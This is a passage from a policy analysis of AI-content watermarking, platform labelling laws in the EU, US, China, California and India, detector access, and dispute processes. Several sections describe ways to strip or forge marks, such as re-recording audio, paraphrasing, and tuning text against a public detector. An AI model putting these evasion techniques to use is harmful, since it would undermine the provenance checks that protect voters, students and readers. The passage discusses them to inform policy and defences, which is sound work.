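YouTube said in 2025 that people uploaded more than 20 million videos to it on an average day. If a developer tested all of them with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked items, the rate Google used in its image test, it would get about 20,000 false matches a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. The reviewers would also need evidence beyond the video itself, such as the developer's logs, because nobody can see or hear whether a watermark is there.

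Other developers would have the same duty. About 100 organisations have signed the marking part of the EU's Code. If each of 100 developers tested every upload, they would run two billion checks a day on this one site. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, 9.5% of genuine videos would be wrongly flagged by at least one of them.

A stricter threshold would greatly reduce the number of false matches. At one error in a million, each developer would get 20 a day, and all 100 together would get 2,000, which a platform could handle. Some videos contain enough of a watermark to make this threshold possible, though short or heavily edited ones may not. So false matches aren't a decisive objection for video. The duplicated work is a stronger objection, because 100 firms would each fetch and decode the same 20 million files, when YouTube could check them once as they arrive.

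The numbers for messages are much larger. Facebook said in 2020 that people sent about 100 billion WhatsApp messages a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a million would still produce 100,000 false matches a day. Most messages are also far too short to contain a usable watermark.

Platforms already label content on a large scale. TikTok's systems have labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Platforms can do this because every upload passes through their servers.

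Checking everything would also affect some groups more than others. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which students got the same permitted AI help with their essays. The AI changed more words in essays by non-native English speakers, which left stronger watermarks, so detectors wrongly flagged those essays more often. In an audio benchmark covering 25 languages, detectors were more likely to find a watermark in unmarked speech if the speaker was a woman and the recording had been altered in certain ways. Nemecek and colleagues point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor China's labelling rules require anyone to measure error rates for different groups. These differences matter more when software checks everyone's posts without their permission than when a reporter checks one suspicious file.

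### Reasons to want the duty anyway

People who are convinced by a fake recording have no reason to check it with a detector on the developer's website. If developers had to search for their outputs and label them where they appear, these people would see a warning anyway. Some would still be influenced by the fake, as Clark and Lewandowsky found, but far fewer than without a warning.

The duty would also give developers a strong reason to improve their watermarks, because a company that has to find its own outputs on social networks will quickly learn whether its watermark survives there. If the company's responsibility ended when the customer downloaded the file, it could add a watermark that satisfied the regulator and never check whether it still worked after that.

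A developer may also know that a particular output is dangerous. Suppose the voice company notices that a customer has cloned a candidate's voice and made it tell supporters to stay at home. The company could send a fingerprint of that file to the large platforms, which could watch for matches. This would take far less work than looking for everything the company has ever made, and it would intrude less on other people. The company would have to keep some record of its outputs and judge which customers mean harm, and it would sometimes mistake a satirist for a fraudster. But these drawbacks seem acceptable for a few high-risk uses, such as cloning politicians' voices just before an election.

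Finally, some developers own platforms where their outputs appear. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Instagram and ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. These companies don't need anyone's permission to check uploads or show labels, so most of the practical objections don't apply to them.

### Privacy and the EU's ban on general monitoring

A developer that searches for its own outputs has to process everybody else's posts too. It would also learn where its customers publish. It could match a clip on an anonymous account with its log and find the name on the customer's credit card. That would be very useful to somebody investigating the political consultant, but dangerous for a dissident who had used the same voice generator to disguise their voice.

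European law restricts compulsory searching of this kind. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bars any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. An intermediary is a service that carries other people's content, such as an internet provider or a social network. The ban is older than the Act, and the Court of Justice of the EU has ruled on it several times.

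In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian music-rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The EU's Court of Justice refused to allow this, and it ruled the same way on a social network in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). A search for every AI-generated file would look very similar. The court was more permissive in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), where an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insult that a national court had found unlawful. It ruled that national courts may order a platform to remove identical copies of such a post, and equivalent ones if the platform can find them without making its own legal assessment. A duty to watch for one known fake is therefore much more likely to be lawful than a duty to look for all AI content.

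The ban may be getting weaker. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian marketplace. The court held that the marketplace had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and could not rely on its intermediary protection to avoid data protection law. The ruling concerned particularly intimate personal data, so it doesn't support checking every AI-generated image, but it could matter for sexual deepfakes.

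Read literally, Article 8 doesn't protect platforms from a developer's search, because it bans obligations on intermediaries and the developer isn't acting as one. This loophole seems weak, because the platform would still have to open all its users' posts to inspection. In the two SABAM cases, the court relied on fundamental rights, including users' rights to data protection and to receive information, as well as on the ban itself. Legislators can amend Article 8 far more easily than they can change those rights. A label is less drastic than the blocking in those cases, but the inspection before it is much the same.

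In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights also protected encrypted messages. Russia had ordered Telegram to help decrypt users' messages, with the stated purpose of fighting terrorism. The court held that weakening encryption for all users was disproportionate to that purpose. Labelling AI content is a less compelling reason to weaken encryption.

### Compelled labels in the United States

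In the United States, labelling is the main difficulty because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

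A notice that a file's signed metadata names OpenAI's image generator is almost purely factual. The label "suspected AI-generated" is harder to defend because it is a judgement that may be wrong. The courts also haven't settled whether the *Zauderer* test applies when the government makes a platform put notices on other people's political speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feed, and how to show it, as the platform's own expression. Later that year, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, finding that the reports would force the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

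Two California laws on election deepfakes have failed in court. One restricted deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, noting that the label would have filled the whole screen in his video. The judge struck the law down in August 2025. The other law required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. The same judge held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publishers of what their users post.

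These rulings don't make all AI labels unlawful in the United States. They suggest that a law is most likely to survive a legal challenge if it requires platforms to pass on information already in the file, and least likely if platforms must decide which political content is deceptive. They also mean that a developer's duty to have its outputs labelled could fail because of the platform's rights, even if the developer were willing to comply.

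### How China divides the work

China has the most detailed rules on who adds a mark, who looks for it and who shows the public a label. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies as *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually known in English as the labelling Measures. They took effect on 1 September 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), a compulsory national standard numbered GB 45438-2025, gives the technical details.

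The service that generates the content has to add a label people can see or hear if the public might otherwise be misled. The standard's examples include chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps and images generated from text. The letters on an image must be at least 5% as tall as its shortest side, so an image 1,000 pixels high and 1,500 wide needs letters at least 50 pixels high. A video must show the label for at least two seconds, starting from the first frame. An audio recording needs either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". If the service lets people download or copy the content, the file must contain the label too.

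The service must also put a hidden mark in the file's metadata, a short record named "AIGC". It contains a code showing whether the content is AI-generated, the name or code of the service, and a unique number for the item. It also has fields for the platform that later publishes the file. The Measures encourage watermarks and the standard permits them, but neither requires one, so the only compulsory hidden mark is metadata, which is easy to strip out. The record doesn't have to be signed either, so somebody could add a false one to a genuine photograph.

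The platform then has to read the metadata of what its users upload. What it must tell the public depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What the public sees | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden mark that identifies the item as AI-generated | AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden mark, but the user declares that AI made it | Possibly AI-generated | 2 |
| No hidden mark or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |

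It is a little odd that a user's own admission leads only to a "possibly" label. The requirement in the third row is the most ambitious, because it covers content that nobody has marked or declared. But the Measures set no accuracy standard for recognising traces. As worded, they require a platform to label an item once it has detected them, and it isn't clear how hard the platform has to look.

The platform adds the result to the file's metadata, along with its own name and item number, so the next site that receives the file can read them. This helps keep the label from disappearing when people repost the file, but it also spreads mistakes. If a platform wrongly labels a genuine video of a flood as suspected synthetic content, the file can carry that label to other sites, and the Measures give the person who filmed it no procedure for challenging the label.

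Users must declare AI content when they post it. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and, if so, check the labelling materials before listing the apps. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the marks, or supply tools for doing so. In Europe, by contrast, the promise not to market removal tools binds only firms that have signed the Code.

A customer, such as a film studio, that has a good reason to avoid the visible label can ask for a version with only the hidden mark. The service may provide it if its user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling, but it must keep logs, including a record of who received the content, for at least six months.

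Suppose the political consultant tried the same trick with a Chinese voice service. The download would begin with a spoken notice, which the consultant could cut out illegally or avoid by asking for the version without it. Playing the file in the kitchen and re-recording it would remove the metadata. If the consultant then lied to the platform about the recording's origin, the platform would label it only if it noticed traces of synthesis despite the noise. However, an investigator who identified the voice service would have a good chance of finding the consultant, because earlier Chinese rules require such services to verify their users' real identities. Those rules remove anonymity for every customer, including those who do nothing wrong.

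### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Before the Measures took effect, China's regulator ran a campaign from April to June 2025 that dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, partly over inadequate labels, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that in November the regulator ordered a group of mobile apps to correct their labelling and had some removed from app stores or shut down.

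The first big action against users came in February 2026, when platforms penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The violations included invented stories and impersonations of public figures.

In April the regulator found that ByteDance's video editor Jianying, character app Maoxiang and image and video generator Jimeng had not labelled AI content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). It summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of the penalties, so outsiders can't tell whether they were large enough to matter to a company of ByteDance's size.

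Since May, everyone who posts a short video in China has had to choose a label first. There are six choices: fictional or acted content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, and "no label needed", which viewers don't see. CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) reports that state television reporters tried to upload videos to 12 platforms and that ten required a choice. The shopping company JD and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao let the reporters post without choosing a label. The regulator also wants platforms to review older videos and correct their labels.

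About two months later, the regulator announced that platforms had removed 241,000 short videos, acted against 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times (Xinhuanet, *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台*, 2026). These figures cover all the labels, not only those for AI. The regulator's published examples did not specifically involve AI. They were acted scenes that viewers might take for real life, such as a single father delivering takeaway meals with a small child. In one respect, a rule that covers such scenes is better than a rule about AI alone, because an actor can deceive people as well as a synthetic video can, and viewers most need to know that what they are watching is fictional. But the broader rule also gives the authorities far more speech to police.

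By September, the second phase of a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included false information and impersonation, as well as vulgar content. Platforms expanded their databases of faces and cloned voices to help recognise violations. A voice database might help a platform recognise that a recording sounds like a certain politician, but showing that the politician never said the words would require a separate test. In November, regulators reported another 47,000 removals and penalties against 3,961 accounts for AI impersonation of public figures, according to Zhang's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026). Some of the accounts had used cloned celebrity voices to sell goods, and two had spread false rumours, such as a claim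 that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease.

China clearly enforces its rules, but these totals don't show how well the labelling works. The regulator's announcements leave out the two figures needed to judge that, which are how much AI content Chinese platforms carry and what share of it is labelled. Fresh removals in November might mean that enforcement was improving or that people were still posting plenty of fakes. The totals also combine work by the regulator, the platforms and the generating services, and none of that work required a developer to search a rival's site.

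### California, India and the Digital Services Act

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will impose duties on platforms from 1 January 2027. It applies to social networks, file-sharing sites and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the previous year. Messaging services of that size are covered only if they let users send something to more than 100 people at once. This test applies to the whole service, so a family chat isn't exempt just because it is small.

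These platforms must check whether content has provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. They must tell users whether such data exists and which AI system or camera it identifies, and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. X, which removed the metadata from all 200 AI images in Ali's test, would have to keep it or show that doing so isn't technically feasible.

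California's platforms don't have to look for unmarked AI content or ask users to declare it, and the bill has no equivalent of China's "suspected" label. It covers only recognised standards, which probably excludes a developer's private watermark. A platform could therefore comply fully and show no notice on the kitchen recording, even if the watermark had survived and the developer's own tool could read it. This is a serious gap, although the narrow approach is probably also why the law has a decent chance in American courts.

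Assembly Bill 853 also forbids websites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly hosting ones that don't add the disclosures California requires. This resembles WITNESS's proposal for hosting sites, and it is one of the few rules meant to cover open-weight models. Platforms face the same daily $5,000 penalties as developers, but the bill doesn't apply daily penalties to hosting sites, so their penalties may be smaller.

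Amendments to India's rules for internet intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, require more of platforms. A social network with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use appropriate technical measures to verify the answer, and prominently label synthetic content. The definition of synthetic content covers realistic sound and pictures but excludes text and routine editing. Services that create such content must add a label and, where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The government dropped a draft requirement that visible labels cover at least 10% of the picture.

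The duty to verify is the most demanding part. In India, a platform can't rely on the consultant's statement alone that the recording is real. If it knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content, it risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. A cautious platform may therefore label anything that looks doubtful, including genuine recordings that embarrass a politician.

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a looser approach. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 35 lists possible steps, including prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, and giving users an easy way to flag such content themselves. This measure covers fakes edited by hand as well as those made with AI. But a platform may be able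 to show that other measures deal with the risk well enough, and Article 8 still rules out a general duty to monitor. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so the provision could have real force if the Commission found a platform's labelling inadequate.

### How much platforms label

The best evidence on labelling comes from people who post AI content and count how much of it gets labelled. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put up 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about a third of them (169). Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

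The Washington Post made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had signed metadata naming OpenAI, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't look. One video can't give a reliable rate of labelling, but this was the easiest possible case because the file's metadata identified its source.

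Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved:

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

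Some of these failures began with the developer. Meta didn't seem to be adding signed metadata to images and videos from its own AI website, although it helps to run the group behind the standard. Where the developer had added the metadata, labelling could work very well. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models. The device that Indicator used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared, which suggests that ordinary software problems explain some of the missing labels.

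Indicator's two audits don't measure how much AI content is labelled in everyday use. The testers used well-known tools and didn't try to hide anything, so the audits' labelling rates should be higher than those for content from open-weight models or from people trying to deceive. But ordinary users sometimes declare their AI content, which could raise the everyday rate. AI Forensics, a research group that examines platforms, looked at what people had posted. About half of the AI imagery it found in TikTok's search results was labelled. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but that was 3 posts out of 13, too small a sample to show much.

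Instagram's labelling rate of 14% in the March audit is below the threshold of roughly 17% from the German experiment. Below that threshold, labels may do more harm than good. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the threshold was calculated for all AI images and the audit used a small, selected set.

All these audits took place before the European and Californian marking duties began in August 2026, and before California's platform duties. Repeating them in spring 2027 would be a good test of whether the laws have made a difference.

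### Why developers can't do it alone

A duty to search for and label content can't rest on developers alone, because they don't hold the files posted on other companies' networks, would duplicate each other's searches, and can't display the labels. If the law fined a voice company whenever an unlabelled copy of its output appeared on another company's network, the voice company would be fined for the network's decision not to label it. The voice company might respond by leaving the market, or by keeping so much information about its customers that this did more harm than the unlabelled copies.

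Platforms can't find and label AI-generated content on their own either, as the missing labels on Meta's images show. When a developer leaves out the mark, the platform has to rely on forensic detection, which is less accurate and harder to defend in court. The OpenAI results are encouraging because the label appeared every time on three platforms, with fairly little effort from the developer or the platforms.

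Large platforms should therefore have to check public uploads for marks and show what they find. Developers should have to make their marks, including watermarks, readable at that scale, since so many files lose their metadata. A developer that learns of a harmful fake made with its system should also have to send the platforms a fingerprint of it. That duty would cover only known files, so it is much closer to what the Court of Justice allowed in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* than to what it refused in *Scarlet Extended*. The full duty to find and label is fair only for a company that owns both the generator and the platform, and only for its own outputs in public posts there.

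Searches for AI-generated content should exclude private messages. A messaging app could still help by preserving the marks in forwarded files and letting recipients check for them on their own phones. A voter who received a recording from a cousin could then tap it to see whether it contained a readable mark, without anyone else having to know they had checked.

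## Who runs the detector, who may use it and who checks it

When that voter taps the recording, the voice company supplies the answer. The company designed the watermark, holds the key and decided how strong a match must be before the tool reports one, so the voter has to trust the company's result.

The company also has an interest in the detector's result. If one of its outputs has caused a scandal, "no watermark found" is a convenient result, and a strict threshold makes it more likely. The company can benefit without lying, by being slow to improve a detector that misses things. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) also raises the possibility that a developer could sell unmarked text to selected customers while marking everyone else's, which outsiders testing ordinary accounts would not notice.

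It makes sense for developers to run detectors, since they have the keys and the expertise. But running one involves decisions that affect people who never chose to use the product. The developer sets the threshold, chooses who may submit items and decides how verdicts are worded. It also handles disputes over verdicts and controls who can inspect the keys.

### The main detectors in early December 2026

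Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector for that text is in private preview. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can ask for access, as can some businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the law. The list doesn't include private individuals. Anyone can use a separate tool, the Claude Content Checker, but it reads only the signed metadata in files.

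OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, although businesses anywhere that build on its models can turn the watermark on. Its text detector is open only to approved research, academic and similar institutions that study how well watermarks work and how people understand the results. Under that wording, a newspaper trying to find out whether ChatGPT wrote a leaked memo doesn't qualify, even though the EU's Code lists journalists among the experts who should have access. OpenAI says it may change its approach, which will probably be necessary.

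Anyone can use OpenAI's checker on images, audio and PDFs, and other software can query it too. Newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for a higher limit on the number of checks they run, but a bank that wants to screen for fraud can't get one.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 and has published the software, including a detector. Researchers can use the software to study the method on open-weight models, but not to check Gemini's text, because Google keeps that key private. For images and video, maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool* reports that Google is extending its checks to Search, Gemini and Chrome, which would reach far more people than any specialist website.

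The position at Meta and Microsoft is less clear. Both have promised free detection by signing the Code, but Microsoft also resells other firms' models. Claude's text carries Anthropic's watermark when a customer gets it through Microsoft's cloud, while OpenAI tells customers who use its models there to ask Microsoft which outputs are marked. A reporter who knows that a memo came from a company's chatbot may still not know whose detector to try.

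### What the threshold and the verdict hide

OpenAI published test results for its text watermark in October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology, at a target false positive rate of 1%. A reporter looking for a lead might accept that rate of false positives, but a university disciplinary committee shouldn't accept it.

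No single threshold suits both of them, and a tool that returns only "detected" or "not detected" hides which threshold the developer chose. Google's published detector is a little better because it can also return "uncertain". Nemecek and colleagues point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that these detectors already calculate a score, which the public interfaces reduce to a verdict.

People can also misread a correct verdict. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Translations are watermarked too, because Claude chooses every word of them. If a woman in Kraków has Claude translate her letter of complaint from Polish into English, a detector would correctly find a watermark even though she wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes how press officers'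 own press releases could acquire an AI mark when they use Claude to tidy them up.

Anthropic describes a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have generated or processed the content, and OpenAI says a mark doesn't establish who the author is. Somebody who forwards the result to an employer can easily leave out these caveats.

### Fears and assurances that outsiders can't test

After Anthropic announced its watermark in August, users mainly complained that it would make Claude's writing worse, that it secretly identified them, that it was easy to remove and that it was impossible to remove. Anthropic replied that the watermark had no practical effect on quality, carried no identifying information and would survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

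Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can't verify most of the complaints or assurances about Claude's watermark, and that this is a more serious failure than any problem with watermarking itself. They sorted the claims by what it would take to settle each one. Anybody can check whether Claude's text contains hidden characters, and Anthropic's account of this has held up. To find out whether the watermark affects quality, researchers would need answers from the same Claude model with the watermark on and off, which only Anthropic can supply. Answering questions about the keys would require an independent auditor, and no body currently exists to accredit one.

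On some points, one side is more plausible than the other. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the published method on two open-weight models, the watermark changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did. Anthropic may use other settings, but its watermark is unlikely to ruin Claude's prose. The complaints about removal also contradict each other, and the evidence on editing supports Anthropic's more moderate claim. On privacy, though, outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's own statements.

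Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Developers should release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score.
2. They should disclose their settings, including whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text and how much of their output this leaves unmarked.
3. An accredited auditor should inspect how they manage their keys, and people should be able to dispute a verdict without relying on the developer alone.
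4. Everyone should test watermarks under the same protocol and report the results by language and type of content.
5. All developers should accept queries in a common format and return scores with stated error rates.

Any developer could adopt the first two immediately and at little cost. Turning the watermark off for a test, for example, only requires changing a setting. The other three need institutions that no single firm can create. The European Commission has some leverage here, because Article 50(7) of the AI Act allows it to impose common rules if the voluntary Code proves inadequate.

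Publishing a score would help attackers. Someone trying to remove a watermark could use the score to see whether each edit had weakened it, whereas with a yes-or-no verdict they could see only when they had succeeded. It would be safer to give scores to auditors, researchers and people facing an accusation, and to give everyone else a verdict. Nemecek and colleagues themselves allow for restricting scores to accredited parties.

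### One key for each customer

Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key would allow anyone to recover information about a user. That may well be true, but if a developer gives each customer a different key, a watermark can identify a customer without containing any information about them.

Text generated for one customer would then get a high average score with that customer's key and about 0.5 with all the others. To find out who generated an anonymous pamphlet, the developer would try every key and see which one gave a high score. It wouldn't need to hide a name or account number in the text, although some watermarks do.

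Trying a million keys gives a million chances of a false match, so the developer would need a much stricter threshold. To keep the overall chance of naming an innocent customer to 1%, it could allow each key a false positive rate of only one in 100 million. With the single-layer formula and the same favourable assumptions as before, this takes about 1,330 tokens of unedited text, such as a 1,000-word pamphlet. That is a little over twice the 590 tokens needed to establish that the text came from the system at all.

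Without the keys, text marked with a shared key looks the same as text marked with a personal one. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can distinguish the two arrangements, which may be slightly too strong. With a fixed key, the software keeps favouring the same words after the same four tokens, so a researcher could send one prompt thousands of times from two accounts and compare the answers. If one account favoured "grey" and the other "overcast" in the same place, they would probably have different keys. But a developer may also change its keys regularly for security, and even if two accounts share a key, a third may have a special one. The test might therefore expose a careless developer, but it could never prove that a developer doesn't use personal keys.

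Developers can already trace text through their logs if they keep them. Personal keys would be worse for privacy in one respect, because a firm can delete its logs but can't delete the pattern from a pamphlet that people have copied. If the firm kept its keys, a government could demand in 2036 that it identify somebody who wrote anonymously in 2026. The European Commission takes the view that marks may not be used to process information about a creator, which should prevent this in Europe. To check that firms comply, somebody still has to see how many keys exist, how the software assigns them to accounts and who can use them. Auditors already do similar work in other fields that depend on secret keys.

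### Open or closed

A detector that anyone can use helps the people whom a fake might fool, but it also helps whoever made the fake. A student who has generated an essay can reword a few sentences, check it again and stop when the tool no longer finds the watermark. An attacker can also adjust a racist tract until the detector attributes it to a particular chatbot. If developers restrict access, both attacks become harder, but ordinary readers can't check a text. Many of them will turn to commercial forensic tools, which don't have the watermark key.

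For text, forgery is probably a bigger worry than removal. If outsiders can fake a watermark, it is no longer good evidence against anyone. Removal matters less because a student can ask another model to paraphrase the whole essay and be fairly confident that the watermark is gone without checking it with a detector.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer uses two watermark keys and makes one available through a public detector. Anyone can check a text against that key for a provisional answer. If the result matters, the developer then tests the text against both keys and makes the final decision. A forger can tune a text only to the public key, so the private test catches most forgeries. In experiments with open-weight models, access to the public detector also gave little advantage to people trying to remove a mark.

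OpenAI already accepts some of these risks for images and audio. According to its *Content provenance*, the company limits how many checks each organisation can run and forbids repeated queries aimed at removing or evading a watermark. The limit will slow fraudsters down, though the ban won't deter them.

OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because the detector could miss watermarks and produce false positives. It had similar worries in 2024, when it had built a text watermark but not released it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* reports that the company feared even a low error rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale. The fear is reasonable, because employers and teachers would use an open tool on short texts and ignore the warnings. But it doesn't justify closing the detector for every text. A developer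 could let anyone check passages of more than, say, 1,500 tokens at a threshold of one error in a million, return "too short" for anything shorter, and keep the more sensitive version for experts.

### Languages and groups

OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official languages of the EU and measured how often its detector recognised the answers. With false positives at 1%, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish.

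This mainly affects people who get a negative result. Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT, with its watermark on, wrote a particular article. If the detector finds nothing, that chance falls to about 24% for a Spanish article but only to 37% for a Romanian one. A positive result would be almost equally strong evidence in both languages. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for particular languages, and it reports that doing so raised detection rates in languages where they had been below 60%.

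Publishing results by language is good practice but still uncommon. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Nemecek and colleagues looked at seven major benchmarks for watermarks in text, images, audio and video. Only the audio benchmark reported results for different languages or groups of people. It found more false positives for women's speech and unusual rates of missed watermarks in Georgian and Esperanto. Nobody seems to have tested whether image watermarks work as well on Arabic calligraphy, for example, as on holiday photographs.

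Text detection is likely to work differently across languages. The software that splits text into tokens usually has a vocabulary built mainly from English, so it splits the same sentence into more tokens in Chinese or Arabic, which changes how many scores the detector can use. The model may also have more freedom in choosing each token in some languages than in others.

A missed watermark and a false accusation harm different people, so an overall accuracy figure can hide an injustice. The essays by non-native English speakers did contain the watermark, but the students had used AI only as permitted. A stricter threshold for non-native speakers would make accusation rates more equal, but the university would have to sort students by background before checking their work. It would be simpler to stop treating a watermark as proof of cheating where students may use AI for corrections.

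### Contesting a verdict

Suppose a university has access to Anthropic's detector and finds a watermark in a student's 1,500-word essay. The student says she has never used Claude. If she were accused of plagiarism, she could read the source she had supposedly copied and show that her essay was different. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported academics' warnings that forensic classifiers offer no such source, which leaves accused students with little means of defending themselves. A watermark is much better evidence, but she can't check it either, because she can't see the pattern or repeat the calculation.

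She also isn't allowed to use the detector, although the university is. Under the EU's Code, the university can obtain a signed copy of the result, which would prove what the detector returned but not that it was right. If she complains to Anthropic, the company will decide whether its own finding was correct.

At a minimum, she should get the score, the threshold, the number of tokens and the error rate for essays of that length and language. Running the detector again wouldn't help much, since the same text and key will normally produce the same score. It would be more useful for an independent laboratory to run it on a thousand essays that students wrote on the same subject before chatbots existed. If the detector flagged 30 of them, the advertised error rate of 1% would be wrong for this kind of essay, perhaps because everyone quotes the same passages. The university should also look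 at her drafts and talk to her about the essay. OpenAI similarly advises users of its image and audio checker to combine automated decisions with human review when the stakes are high.

### Who else could do it

People can already check signed metadata without having to trust the developer. Checking a signature doesn't require the secret key that creates it, so Anthropic can open its file checker to everyone without helping forgers. Researchers are trying to give text watermarks the same property. *DHMark* (2026) calls it public verifiability and distinguishes it from merely letting the public run a detector, which may teach people how to forge the mark. Even a perfect scheme of this kind would show only that a text contains genuine marked passages, since somebody could have added to the text or cut it afterwards.

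*DHMark* also describes PVMark, a method that leaves the key with the developer. The developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm, without learning the key, that the developer ran the detector correctly. This would help the accused student, because the developer couldn't invent a result. But the proof wouldn't show that the threshold was sensible or that the developer had no other keys.

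A shared detector would solve the problem of tools that don't work across different firms' systems. T. J. Thomson of RMIT University in Melbourne told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that checking will remain "piecemeal and fraught" until they do. Signatories of the EU's Code have until February to improve this. But if the shared tool only forwards each text to the firms, they still decide the answers. It can also produce more false positives, as 100 developers checking the same videos would. To keep the combined false positive rate of 20 detectors to 1%, each detector's rate would have to be one in 2,000. In the single-layer formula, this raises the required text length from 590 tokens to about 770, which seems acceptable.

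An accredited third party could hold copies of the keys, test the detectors and hear appeals. This would address the conflict of interest, provided that developers don't choose and pay their own auditor. The main danger is theft. A laboratory holding 20 firms' keys would attract thieves, who could use them to forge or remove all 20 firms' watermarks. Inspecting the keys at each firm's premises would be safer than collecting copies, but slower when somebody needs an urgent answer.

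A public body would have the legal power to demand access, and the international treaty on illicit tobacco sets a precedent by barring governments from leaving the tracing of cigarettes to the industry. But governments have their own interest in the detector's results. If the kitchen recording had been a real recording of a minister, the minister's government might have wanted to announce that it was synthetic. A government with access to personal keys could also identify its anonymous critics.

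Dividing the work is probably the most sensible arrangement. Developers would run the everyday detectors because they can do it most cheaply. A regulator would appoint independent laboratories, funded by a levy on developers, to publish error rates, inspect the keys and retest disputed items. The regulator would never need to hold a key. The accused student and the candidate could both take their cases to a laboratory that neither the developer nor the government controlled.

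## Liability when an undetected output causes harm

An independent laboratory could establish that the voice company's system made the kitchen recording, but the candidate would have to sue to get any compensation.

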